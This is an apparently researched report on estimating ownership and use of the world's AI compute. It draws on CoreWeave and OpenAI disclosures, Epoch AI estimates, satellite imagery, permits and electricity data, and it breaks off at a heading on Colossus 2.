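CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, publishes far more about its chips than the hyperscalers do. In the filing for its 2025 stock market listing, it reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts (MW) of capacity at the end of 2024, up from 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW a year earlier. It therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Epoch AI assumes that the megawatts refer to IT power, the power drawn by the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Nearly all the GPUs Nvidia sold in 2024 were from the Hopper generation, so 1,472 watts is a good estimate of what one H100 needs, including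 its share of the server and network.

For 2025, CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which rose from 360 MW to 850 MW. Epoch AI converts the extra megawatts to chips, using 1,472 watts for a Hopper and about 2,100 to 2,300 watts for the newer Blackwell chips. It assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China and installed them after a delay that shrank from one quarter early in the year to about five weeks at the end. This gives about 247,000 more GPUs, and a total of 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of the year. Chips that CoreWeave had bought but could not yet power bring the total to 852,000 H100e (90% interval: 811,000 to 866,000), about 4% of the world's AI compute.

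The upper limit of that interval is only 7% above the lower one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 955,000 to 1.59 million H100e for Google's Nvidia chips, with an upper limit 66% above the lower one.

CoreWeave's interval may be slightly too narrow. In one check, Epoch AI multiplied the 850 MW by the computing power per megawatt at a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle operates for OpenAI. The result was 734,000 H100e, below Epoch AI's interval of 758,000 to 805,000 for CoreWeave's running chips. Epoch AI's simulation varies Nvidia's sales, the installation delay and the power needs of Blackwell chips, but it assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as other buyers. In another check, Epoch AI's estimated chips would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported.

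Epoch AI lists roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute under "Other", with no comparable breakdown. This is more than 3 million H100e, or about 16% of the world total. Dozens of neoclouds may own most of it. Another large category is what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States promote to build national capacity. These accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, but companies own most of the chips, so the category overlaps heavily with neoclouds. Tesla is one of the few owners in the "Other" category with a published figure, 120,000 H100e in September 2025.

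CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is also true when size is measured in H100e, those 15 together own less than 852,000 H100e, and other owners would hold more than 2 million. The unlisted quarter is probably divided among many owners with very small shares, though nobody has published the data to confirm it.

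### Why the owner may not be in control

When a cloud company rents out a chip, Epoch AI credits the chip to the cloud company, not the tenant. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the attribution as informal, with no strict legal or financial test. This affects sites with several owners, such as Colossus 2, a data centre that the AI developer xAI built near Memphis. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, but for simplicity Epoch AI credits all of its compute to xAI, about 280,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will also have joint owners.

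Several companies can also come between a chip's owner and its user. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. A chip could therefore be counted as CoreWeave's while Microsoft leases it and one of Microsoft's customers runs models on it.

Google's 25% share of AI compute is based on ownership and is well above the share Google used itself. Google has said that about half of its AI compute served its cloud business in 2025. Some of that half ran Google's own Gemini models for business customers, and the rest went to outside customers, including Anthropic.

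### Estimates of use

OpenAI has given the best evidence of any AI developer that rents its compute. It disclosed that its data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI converted the 1.9 GW to about 1.7 million H100e, and from that estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating compute.

The range comes largely from uncertainty about how long chips take to start running after a sale. If the delay is one quarter, 16 million H100e are in operation and OpenAI's share is about 11%. If it is two quarters, the figures are 12 million and 14%. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, not counting any time the chips spent with a server assembler.

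In September 2026, Epoch AI published fuller estimates for five developers. These include Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which are both labs inside larger companies, and SpaceXAI, the name xAI has had since SpaceX bought it.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
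| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Data-centre capacity |

Epoch AI converts OpenAI's power to chips much as it does for CoreWeave. The interval extends further below the median than above it, mainly because Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 GW included cooling and other overheads, in which case OpenAI had fewer chips. A second method divides OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by rental prices and gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the first result. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, with 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending.

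Anthropic has not published its power capacity. Epoch AI uses an estimate of 1.4 GW from a memo to investors by OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. The gap may exist because Anthropic added most of its compute late in the year, or because it pays less per watt, since many of its chips are Trainiums and TPUs. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere, which supports a total of around a million H100e.

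For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned and estimates that 69% of them were running. It then guesses that DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half of Google's compute and 57% of the other half. These average to 46%, which is 1.58 million H100e of the running chips. The guesses about DeepMind's share are the weakest step. For Meta, Epoch AI calls its estimate that the lab used about half of the company's compute "vibe-sy", because the recommendation systems behind Meta's feeds and advertising also need a great deal of compute.

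The SpaceXAI figures also vary slightly across Epoch AI's publications. Its documentation gives a median of 635,000 H100e and an interval of 587,000 to 787,000, because it includes the possibility that more of Colossus 2 had been switched on by December.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of operating compute if 16 million H100e were running and 51% if only 12 million were. But if chips took longer to start running, Google and Meta would also have had fewer running, so 51% is too high. In May, Epoch AI judged that the five together probably used less than half.

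Estimates of use also depend on who is credited when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers. Epoch AI includes this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but probably leaves it out for OpenAI, because Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on its own account. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, to nearly 2.2 million H100e.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far. It probably leaves out little computing power. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimates that leading Chinese developers have at most 100 to 200 MW each, apart from ByteDance, which has significantly more.

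### Patel's forecast for OpenAI and Anthropic

Patel gave that estimate in an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, which was mainly about how quickly compute is moving to OpenAI and Anthropic. He expected the two companies together to take about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40% to 50% of the compute added in 2027, reaching half of all new compute by the end of 2027. He also forecast that they would control most of the world's usable computing power towards the end of 2028 if the trend continued.

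The stock of compute includes everything installed in earlier years, so OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of it rises more slowly than their share of new compute. Their share of the stock can pass half only after they have taken more than half of new compute for a while. Patel expects the world to add about 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028, which would bring the total to just over 200 GW. On his figures, the two companies would have about 35 GW at the end of 2027 and would need more than 90% of the 2028 additions to hold half of the world's gigawatts.

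But Patel's forecast is about compute, and newer chips do more per watt. If each year's chips do twice as much per watt as the previous year's, the two companies would need about 58% of the gigawatts added in 2028 to meet the forecast. So the forecast holds only if their share of new compute keeps climbing after it reaches half.

In the same interview, Patel discussed a more extreme case in which the two companies reach 100 GW between them by the end of 2028. They would need 70% to 80% of the compute added that year, and he doubted this would happen. Most compute rents for $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, and he thought the two companies would have to pay $25 million to $50 million to get that much. Amazon, Google and Meta might refuse to sell it. He also thought regulation could keep the two companies from releasing their best models, which would reduce the revenue that lets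 them outbid everyone else.

In Epoch AI's naive illustration, the two companies' compute grows a third faster than the world's and passes half of the total in 2029. The two forecasts are close, but both extend the same recent trend, so their agreement adds little evidence. Patel also counts as Anthropic's the compute that Amazon uses to offer Anthropic's models to Amazon's own customers. A narrower definition would delay the date.

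### A majority by contract

Companies already rent compute from each other, which changes who uses the chips but not who owns them. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX still owns its chips there, so an ownership table would attribute none of them to Anthropic. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026.

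The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* (September 2026) shows how large these contracts can be. If all $517 billion went to rent at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, it would cover roughly 7 to 10 GW for five years, which SemiAnalysis describes as a typical contract length.

A developer could reach a majority by leasing compute. At the end of 2025, the world total was 20 million H100e, and the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of it, or 14.2 million. Suppose a developer with no chips of its own leases 60% of the hyperscalers' compute, about 8.5 million H100e, and another 1.7 million from neoclouds. It would then decide how 10.2 million H100e are used, or 51% of the world total. An ownership table would still show the hyperscalers with 71% and the developer with zero. Estimates of use should eventually show the change, but Epoch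 AI's figures for December 2025 did not come out until September 2026.

An actor that already owns many chips would need to lease fewer to reach half of the total. Google owns about 5 million H100e, so it could reach half by leasing another 5 million, a third of what everyone else owns, as long as it stopped renting out its own.

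## What can satellite images, permits and electricity use reveal?

Researchers can also estimate AI compute from the buildings that house it. A large data centre is visible from orbit and its builders usually need permits, so outsiders can often work out how much power its computers draw, and roughly how many chips that power could run. Unlike a count of sales, this shows where the chips are. It also reveals new capacity early, because builders clear the land and put up roofs long before the chips arrive.

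### Finding a data centre

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres and learns of most of them from company announcements, the news, social media or other databases. For example, it first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, then searched satellite images of Madison County for buildings like one that Amazon had already built in Indiana.

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI identifies it by its combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The cooling units are boxes with fans on top, placed beside the building or on its roof. They have to be outdoors because AI chips give off so much heat in so little space. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary server rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data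 centers*. The backup generators, usually diesel, are plain rectangular boxes in a row along the building. The substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, while in China it often has its own building.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have a resolution of ten metres, enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

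Later images can also show whether a building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on water vapour above the cooling towers, coloured smears left by spinning fans, and cars parked out front as signs of activity at Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. But the Federation of American Scientists' guide, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, treats cars as weak evidence because they show only that staff are present, and says images are better for following construction than operation.

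FAS also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips in a building, their type or the power they use. Images don't show the chips themselves, so estimators have to infer power from cooling and then chips from power, and each inference adds error.

### Permits and announcements

Most data centres need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. The permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each, and sometimes include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Many sites have enough backup to carry their full peak load, so the generators' total capacity is a rough measure of the site's power. But the largest AI data centres increasingly install much less backup than that, so an estimate from generators alone would understate their power.

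Some governments don't publish permits, and some builders don't follow the permits they have. According to FAS, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

Company announcements can be less reliable. Khazna, which is building a 100 MW data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. FAS found that an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August, although Khazna may have meant something different in its announcement. Khazna had originally promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. Anyone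 who relied on the original date would have counted 100 MW more than a year too early.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a cooling unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

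total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Peak PUE compares capacities instead of average use. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it has better evidence.

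Two more formulas convert IT power to compute:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × 8-bit speed of one chip ÷ 8-bit speed of an H100

The server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as memory and ordinary processors. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers.

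Suppose an image shows 60 cooling units that can each remove 2 MW of heat, or 120 MW in all. With a cooling overhead of 1.2, the IT power is 100 MW, and with a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole site can draw 140 MW. Suppose also that each chip is rated at 1,000 watts. When Epoch AI lacks a data sheet for the server, it multiplies the rated power by 1.74 to cover the two overheads, so each chip accounts for 1,740 watts of IT power. The site then has room for about 57,000 chips, or about 115,000 H100e if each chip is twice as fast as an H100.

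The type of chip is often the hardest thing to establish. When no company has disclosed it, Epoch AI infers it from its estimates of what the owner has been buying, assuming that chips start running one quarter after their sale. For example, it assumes that a Google building that opened in early 2026 contains a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7.

The site database is therefore only a partial check on the sales counts. Its power estimates come from separate evidence, but many of its chip types come from the sales data. Conversely, Epoch AI's figure for the chips xAI owns comes from its study of xAI's data centres, and its Amazon figure comes partly from its study of Amazon's. Epoch AI avoids outright circularity by using only the independent parts of the ownership data. Even so, agreement between the two databases about xAI is not evidence that either is right.

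### Seven cooling towers in Omaha

A building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The cooling model gives a total capacity of 210.5 MW based on these measurements, or about 30 MW per tower.

The model's figure can be checked against a permit document, which lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 3 gallons per minute per "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts. This gives 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts, or 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's figure.

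The 210.5 MW is the heat that the towers can remove, and the computers may produce much less. Dividing it by a cooling overhead of 1.2 gives 175 MW, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building. Neither the methodology nor the Omaha page explains the difference. Google may have installed spare towers, or Epoch AI may have had other evidence for a lower figure.

Spare towers probably don't explain the whole discrepancy. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* describes similar buildings in nearby Iowa, also with seven towers and 79 MW each. In January 2026 Epoch AI judged two of them to be running close to full capacity because vapour was rising from five of the seven towers at each. Five towers of the Omaha size could remove 150 MW of heat, although they may have been working well below their limit. The permit confirms the model's measurements of the towers,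 but not how much IT power the towers serve. If they served 175 MW, Omaha would have more than twice the compute that Epoch AI lists.

The Omaha page also shows how much the choice of chip matters. Epoch AI assigns the same IT power to all five buildings, two of which Google has yet to build, but very different amounts of compute:

| Omaha building | Opening date | IT power | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
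| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The assumed chips can differ even for buildings that opened together. Epoch AI dates the first Council Bluffs building and the second Omaha building to the same day in November 2024 and gives them the same power, but it counts 68,000 H100e at Council Bluffs and 48,000 at Omaha. It updated the two pages a month apart, so a revision to its chip estimates may explain the difference.

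### How large are the errors?

Product specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where it had some other reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the predictions were 77% to 118% of that value.

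These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it using the same reference values, and the largest error was higher before the tuning. Another analysis suggests that 80% of IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, there is a one-in-five chance that the true value is outside the range of about 71 to 140 MW.

Other evidence can narrow the range of power estimates. For each building at the Abilene site in Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power, between 139 and 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. FAS reports that Epoch AI's calculations from the cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus had a much wider range, from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

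As with quarterly sales, errors at an owner's sites cancel only if they are unrelated. If an owner had 25 equal sites and the errors were independent, being off by a factor of 1.4 at each site would leave the total off by only about 7%. But companies often reuse a design. If 79 MW is wrong for one of Google's seven-tower buildings, it is probably wrong for all of them, and counting more of them would not reduce the percentage error.

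### Microsoft's 1.5 gigawatts and Amazon's missing fans

When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook the air-cooled condensers outside for evaporative cooling towers. As a result, its model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. For the same fan area, a cooling tower removes much more heat because some of its water evaporates, while an air-cooled unit only blows air over its coils.

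Epoch AI noticed this mistake because the resulting estimate was absurd. A similar one that made a site look 50% too large might have seemed plausible. Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an analyst has to tell them apart before counting fans.

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't cover them, even though one building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Estimators have to rely on permits, generators and company statements instead. (The plans for one data centre in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, include 238 diesel generators.) Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but for now it makes a major owner's compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI lists Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest known AI data centre by IT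 power, at 1,037 MW.

### A list that covers 46% of the world

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that Epoch AI's database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents out of some 15 million worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists 86 sites with 44% of the world's AI compute for September 2026. Epoch AI put the coverage at 46% on 3 December 2026, and the database now has 96 sites.

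The 90% interval for that figure is 30% to 79%. Errors in the power estimates for individual sites can explain only a little of this width. If the estimates for 96 sites had independent errors of the size described above, their total would probably be within 10% of the truth. Most of the uncertainty must therefore come from errors that many sites share, such as a wrong assumption about chip types, or from errors in the world total, which Epoch AI takes from its sales data.

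Let c be the coverage and s an owner's share of the compute on the list. The owner's share of the world's compute is at least c × s, if it owns nothing outside the list. It is at most c × s + (1 − c), if it owns everything outside the list. For an owner with 40% of the listed compute, the limits are:

| Coverage | Lowest possible world share | Highest possible world share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 82% |
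| 46% | 18% | 72% |
| 79% | 32% | 53% |

The upper limits are unrealistic, since no owner has all the unlisted chips, and sales data would rule out most such cases. But they show that a list of sites with 46% coverage can't by itself prove or exclude a majority. An owner of every listed chip might have only 46% of the total, and an owner with no listed chips could in principle hold 54%. A list can do either only when its coverage exceeds one half.

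The list is not a random sample, so the unlisted compute may not have the same owners in the same proportions. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and the list mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Epoch AI also gives priority to large sites, although it accepts smaller ones abroad. The list will therefore overstate the share of an owner such as SpaceXAI, which has most of its chips in two famous data centres, and understate the share of a neocloud with 30 modest sites.

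Epoch AI warns that the many data centres under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. The 96 sites on its list have 19.6 GW of total facility power. If the list covers the same fraction of the world's power as of its compute, it is missing about 23 GW, enough for 460 sites of 50 MW each. Some of that, though nobody knows how much, is surely in large sites that Epoch AI has yet to add.

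Very small sites are also hard to recognise. A site with 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 MW of heat, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying international AI agreements. Cooling towers and large chiller plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 1,000 H100e uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. The paper describes a satellite image classifier that missed four data centres, all between 0.5 and 3.2 MW.

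But half of the world's compute at the end of 2025 would fill a thousand sites of 10,000 H100e each. Leaving aside states that try to hide their compute, sites of 20 to 100 MW are probably the more serious gap. They are visible to anyone who looks, but there are too many for a small team to examine one by one.

### What electricity statistics measure

National and global electricity figures avoid the problem of missing sites because they aim to cover all data centres. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the best-known ones. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025, an average of about 55 GW, and projects 950 TWh for 2030. In November 2026, the agency repeated its warning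 that demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

Most of the servers in these data centres were not intended for AI. To distinguish AI sites from the rest, the IEA uses a category of "AI-focused" data centres, which Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes as designed for much higher loads than traditional ones. BusinessGreen's *IEA: Electricity use from AI data centres surged 50 per cent in 2025* reports that their electricity use rose by 50% in 2025, while IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts the rise for all data centres at 17%. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030.

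A category of buildings is an imperfect proxy for a count of chips, because it includes any ordinary servers at an AI-focused site and omits accelerators in older data centres. The figures also rely less on metered consumption than they appear to. The IEA calls current consumption substantially uncertain, and the main input to its projections is the industry's own forecast of server shipments, so an error in that forecast would affect the electricity projections.

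Epoch AI's figure for AI's power needs depends even more directly on chip sales. It estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand. To get this figure, Epoch AI multiplies the number of each type of chip sold by the chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The estimate is useful for planning a grid, but researchers cannot use it to check the sales count, because a 20% error in sales would produce a 20% error in gigawatts.

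The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body cited by FAS, puts data centres at 4% to 5% of US electricity use and expects 9% to 17% by 2030. The country uses roughly 4,000 TWh a year, so the current share is about 160 to 200 TWh. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026) added up the electricity use of only the large, publicly visible sites and got 40 to 45 TWh, which it calls a conservative lower bound. Those sites account for about a quarter of the data-centre total. The remainder includes a great deal of ordinary computing, and neither figure shows how much of the electricity goes to AI. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* puts AI at only a few per cent of US electricity use in mid-2026.

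A site's capacity also differs from its consumption. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) estimates consumption by multiplying a site's power capacity by a factor for its stage of development and by a load factor, the average load as a fraction of the maximum. If the capacity figure covers only IT power, it also multiplies by PUE. For example, a planned site with 100 MW of IT power, half of it built, a load factor of 70% and a PUE of 1.2 would use an average of 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 1.2 = 42 MW, or 0.37 TWh a year. Assuming a constant 100 MW would give 0.88 TWh. Epoch AI puts the typical average load of AI data centres at 60% to 80% of capacity.

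Utility records for individual customers would be better evidence than any of these totals. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that computing facilities have a high load that varies little between day and night. However, outsiders seldom see such records, and a site that burns its own gas, as the Abilene site was designed to do at first, may hardly appear in them. Even a perfect record of a building's electricity use would not identify the tenant who uses the chips.

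### Why grid requests overstate demand

Developers must request a grid connection before a data centre can draw power from the grid. In the United Kingdom, such requests cover 140 proposed data centres that could together require 50 GW, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. That is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand.

Much of this capacity will probably never be built. Long waits for a connection encourage developers to apply early, and a developer may apply in several places for a single project, planning to build wherever power is available first. Techyes' *AI electricity demand inflated forecast report* describes speculators who want to build data centres and resell them, and cites a warning by the head of the American power company Vistra that requests may be three to five times too high. If the British requests were inflated to the same degree, the real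 figure would be 10 to 17 GW. Each request also covers the most power a site might draw, and many of the proposed sites may have little to do with AI.

Forecasts that rely on such requests can therefore be too high. Ostrovsky reports that some industry observers blame a recent jump in wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states more on a regional grid operator's flawed forecasts than on actual demand from data centres. Epoch AI's database is stricter, including a planned data centre only after construction has started and only if completion looks reasonably likely. For anyone watching for a majority, requests are best used to choose which sites to check with satellite images.

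### A share of gigawatts or a share of compute?

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share of the world's AI compute at around 11%, measured in gigawatts. A footnote gives the share as 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100 equivalents, because Chinese hardware does less computing per watt.

The 11.5% and 5% figures appear to cover the same chips, so the difference between them seems to come from their units. Europe 2031 credits the gigawatt share to Epoch AI's ownership data, and its 5% matches Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% for Chinese companies. That data excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI also described it as covering only Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon chips. This leaves out Cambricon and smaller Chinese designers, but Cambricon's 2025 sales were about 0.2% of the world total.

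Epoch AI's other estimate for China, about 10% in H100e, counts compute by where it ended up. It covers a different set of chips from the 11% estimate in gigawatts, so the similarity of the two figures doesn't show that the choice of unit makes almost no difference.

To convert one kind of share to the other, let g be an actor's share of the world's gigawatts, and r its compute per watt divided by everyone else's. Its compute share is then:

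g × r ÷ (g × r + 1 − g)

For China, 11.5% of the gigawatts and 5% of the compute imply an r of about 0.4. The gap is similar between individual sites. Huawei's Horinger data centre has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in the US, has 1.11 million on 946 MW, or about 1,180 per megawatt, so Horinger also has about 0.4 times as much compute per megawatt. The two results match so closely partly by chance, because Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of Horinger's racks are in use, which may lower the site's compute per megawatt, and because Chinese companies also own many Nvidia chips.

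Europe 2031 has reasons to use gigawatts, since governments plan power grids in them and the forecast mainly compares the United States with Europe, where the hardware is much the same. But compute per megawatt also varies among American sites. Amazon's New Carlisle campus draws more power than Colossus 2 but has about a quarter less compute, so Colossus 2 has roughly 1.5 times as much compute per megawatt.

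A ratio of that size could hide a majority. An actor with 40% of the world's AI gigawatts, and chips that do 1.5 times as much per watt as everyone else's, would hold exactly half of the compute. Gigawatts can also overstate the share of an actor with inefficient chips. At China's ratio of 0.4, an actor with half of the world's AI gigawatts would hold only about 29% of the compute.

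## How far off were the estimates when better evidence appeared?

Companies sometimes publish a number that researchers have already estimated. This has happened only a few times for AI chips. The table lists the main cases. A ratio above 1 means the estimate was too high.

| Subject of the estimate | Estimate | Better figure | Ratio | Did the estimate come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Trainium2 chips, end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 1.79 | Yes |
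| Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 0.85 | No |
| Nvidia's Hopper chips, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 1.08 | No |
| First cluster at Colossus 2 | 200 MW | 210 MW | 0.95 | Yes |
| Cooling model, several sites | varies | varies | 0.77–1.18 | No, Epoch AI tuned it on these sites |

### Amazon: 2.5 million chips or 1.4 million

In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon told investors that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that figure in March.

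The high estimate came from data centres. Epoch AI had studied two sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, one in Indiana and one in Mississippi. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, it estimates that they held about 714,000 and 320,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. To get from these sites to Amazon's whole stock, it had to guess how much of Anthropic's Trainium2 capacity was at the two sites, and how much of all Trainium2 capacity Anthropic used:

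all Trainium2 chips = chips at the two sites ÷ (sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

Epoch AI's ranges are 70% to 85% for the first share and 60% to 90% for the second. The midpoints give a total of about 1.8 million chips. The lowest values give 2.5 million, the same as the January estimate, and the highest give 1.35 million, close to Amazon's figure. So the site counts may have been nearly right, and most of the error may have come from the two guessed shares. But if the midpoints were correct, then given Amazon's total, the two sites together held only about 810,000 chips, and the site counts were too high. Amazon disclosed only the total, so its figure isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

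Epoch AI's own simulation with these ranges has a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. The interval includes the true figure, but it appears in a methodology that Epoch AI revised after Amazon's disclosure, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

An older forecast would have given a better estimate. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, based on Amazon's allocation of packaging capacity. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024. Together, these figures imply about 1.4 million chips over the two years. In January 2026, though, a forecast almost a year old may well have looked like weaker evidence than photographs of the buildings.

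At 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100e, the 1.1 million chips that didn't exist amount to about 0.73 million H100e, or about 5% of the world total of 15 million that Epoch AI published at the time. If the estimates had given Amazon 3 million of those 15 million, or 20%, removing the nonexistent chips would have lowered its share to 2.27 million out of 14.27 million, or 16%.

### Nvidia: a small error in chips, a larger one in compute

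Jensen Huang's figures for Nvidia are harder to use as a test, because Epoch AI already had them when it published its model. Epoch had also taken Huang's Hopper count into account when adjusting its Hopper prices, so the Blackwell comparison is more informative. The model's Blackwell estimate was 15% too low.

Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but Nvidia was counting each chip's two dies as separate GPUs. Anyone who read the figure as a number of chips would have wrongly concluded that Epoch AI had missed more than half of them.

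The model's total for both generations was 6.84 million chips, about 2% below Huang's 7 million. The two errors cancel much less in computing power, because a Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100s. The model undercounted Blackwells by 460,000, or about 1.15 million H100e, and overcounted Hoppers by 300,000, which offset only 0.3 million of that. Its estimate was therefore about 0.85 million H100e too low, a larger error than the one for Amazon and in the opposite direction.

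Rounding can't explain the Blackwell gap. The model's count comes to about 5 million dies, and Epoch AI notes that the head of a listed company would be more likely to round sales down than up. Perhaps the model assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. At about $28,000 each, the surplus Hoppers represent $8.4 billion, which would buy roughly 210,000 Blackwells at $40,000, a little under half of the gap. Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may also be too high, particularly if Nvidia sold many of the cheaper versions. Some of those are slower, so if Nvidia sold many of them, the error in computing power would be smaller than 0.85 million H100e. Epoch AI decided that the results were close enough and left the difference unresolved.

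### Colossus 2: one gigawatt or a quarter of one

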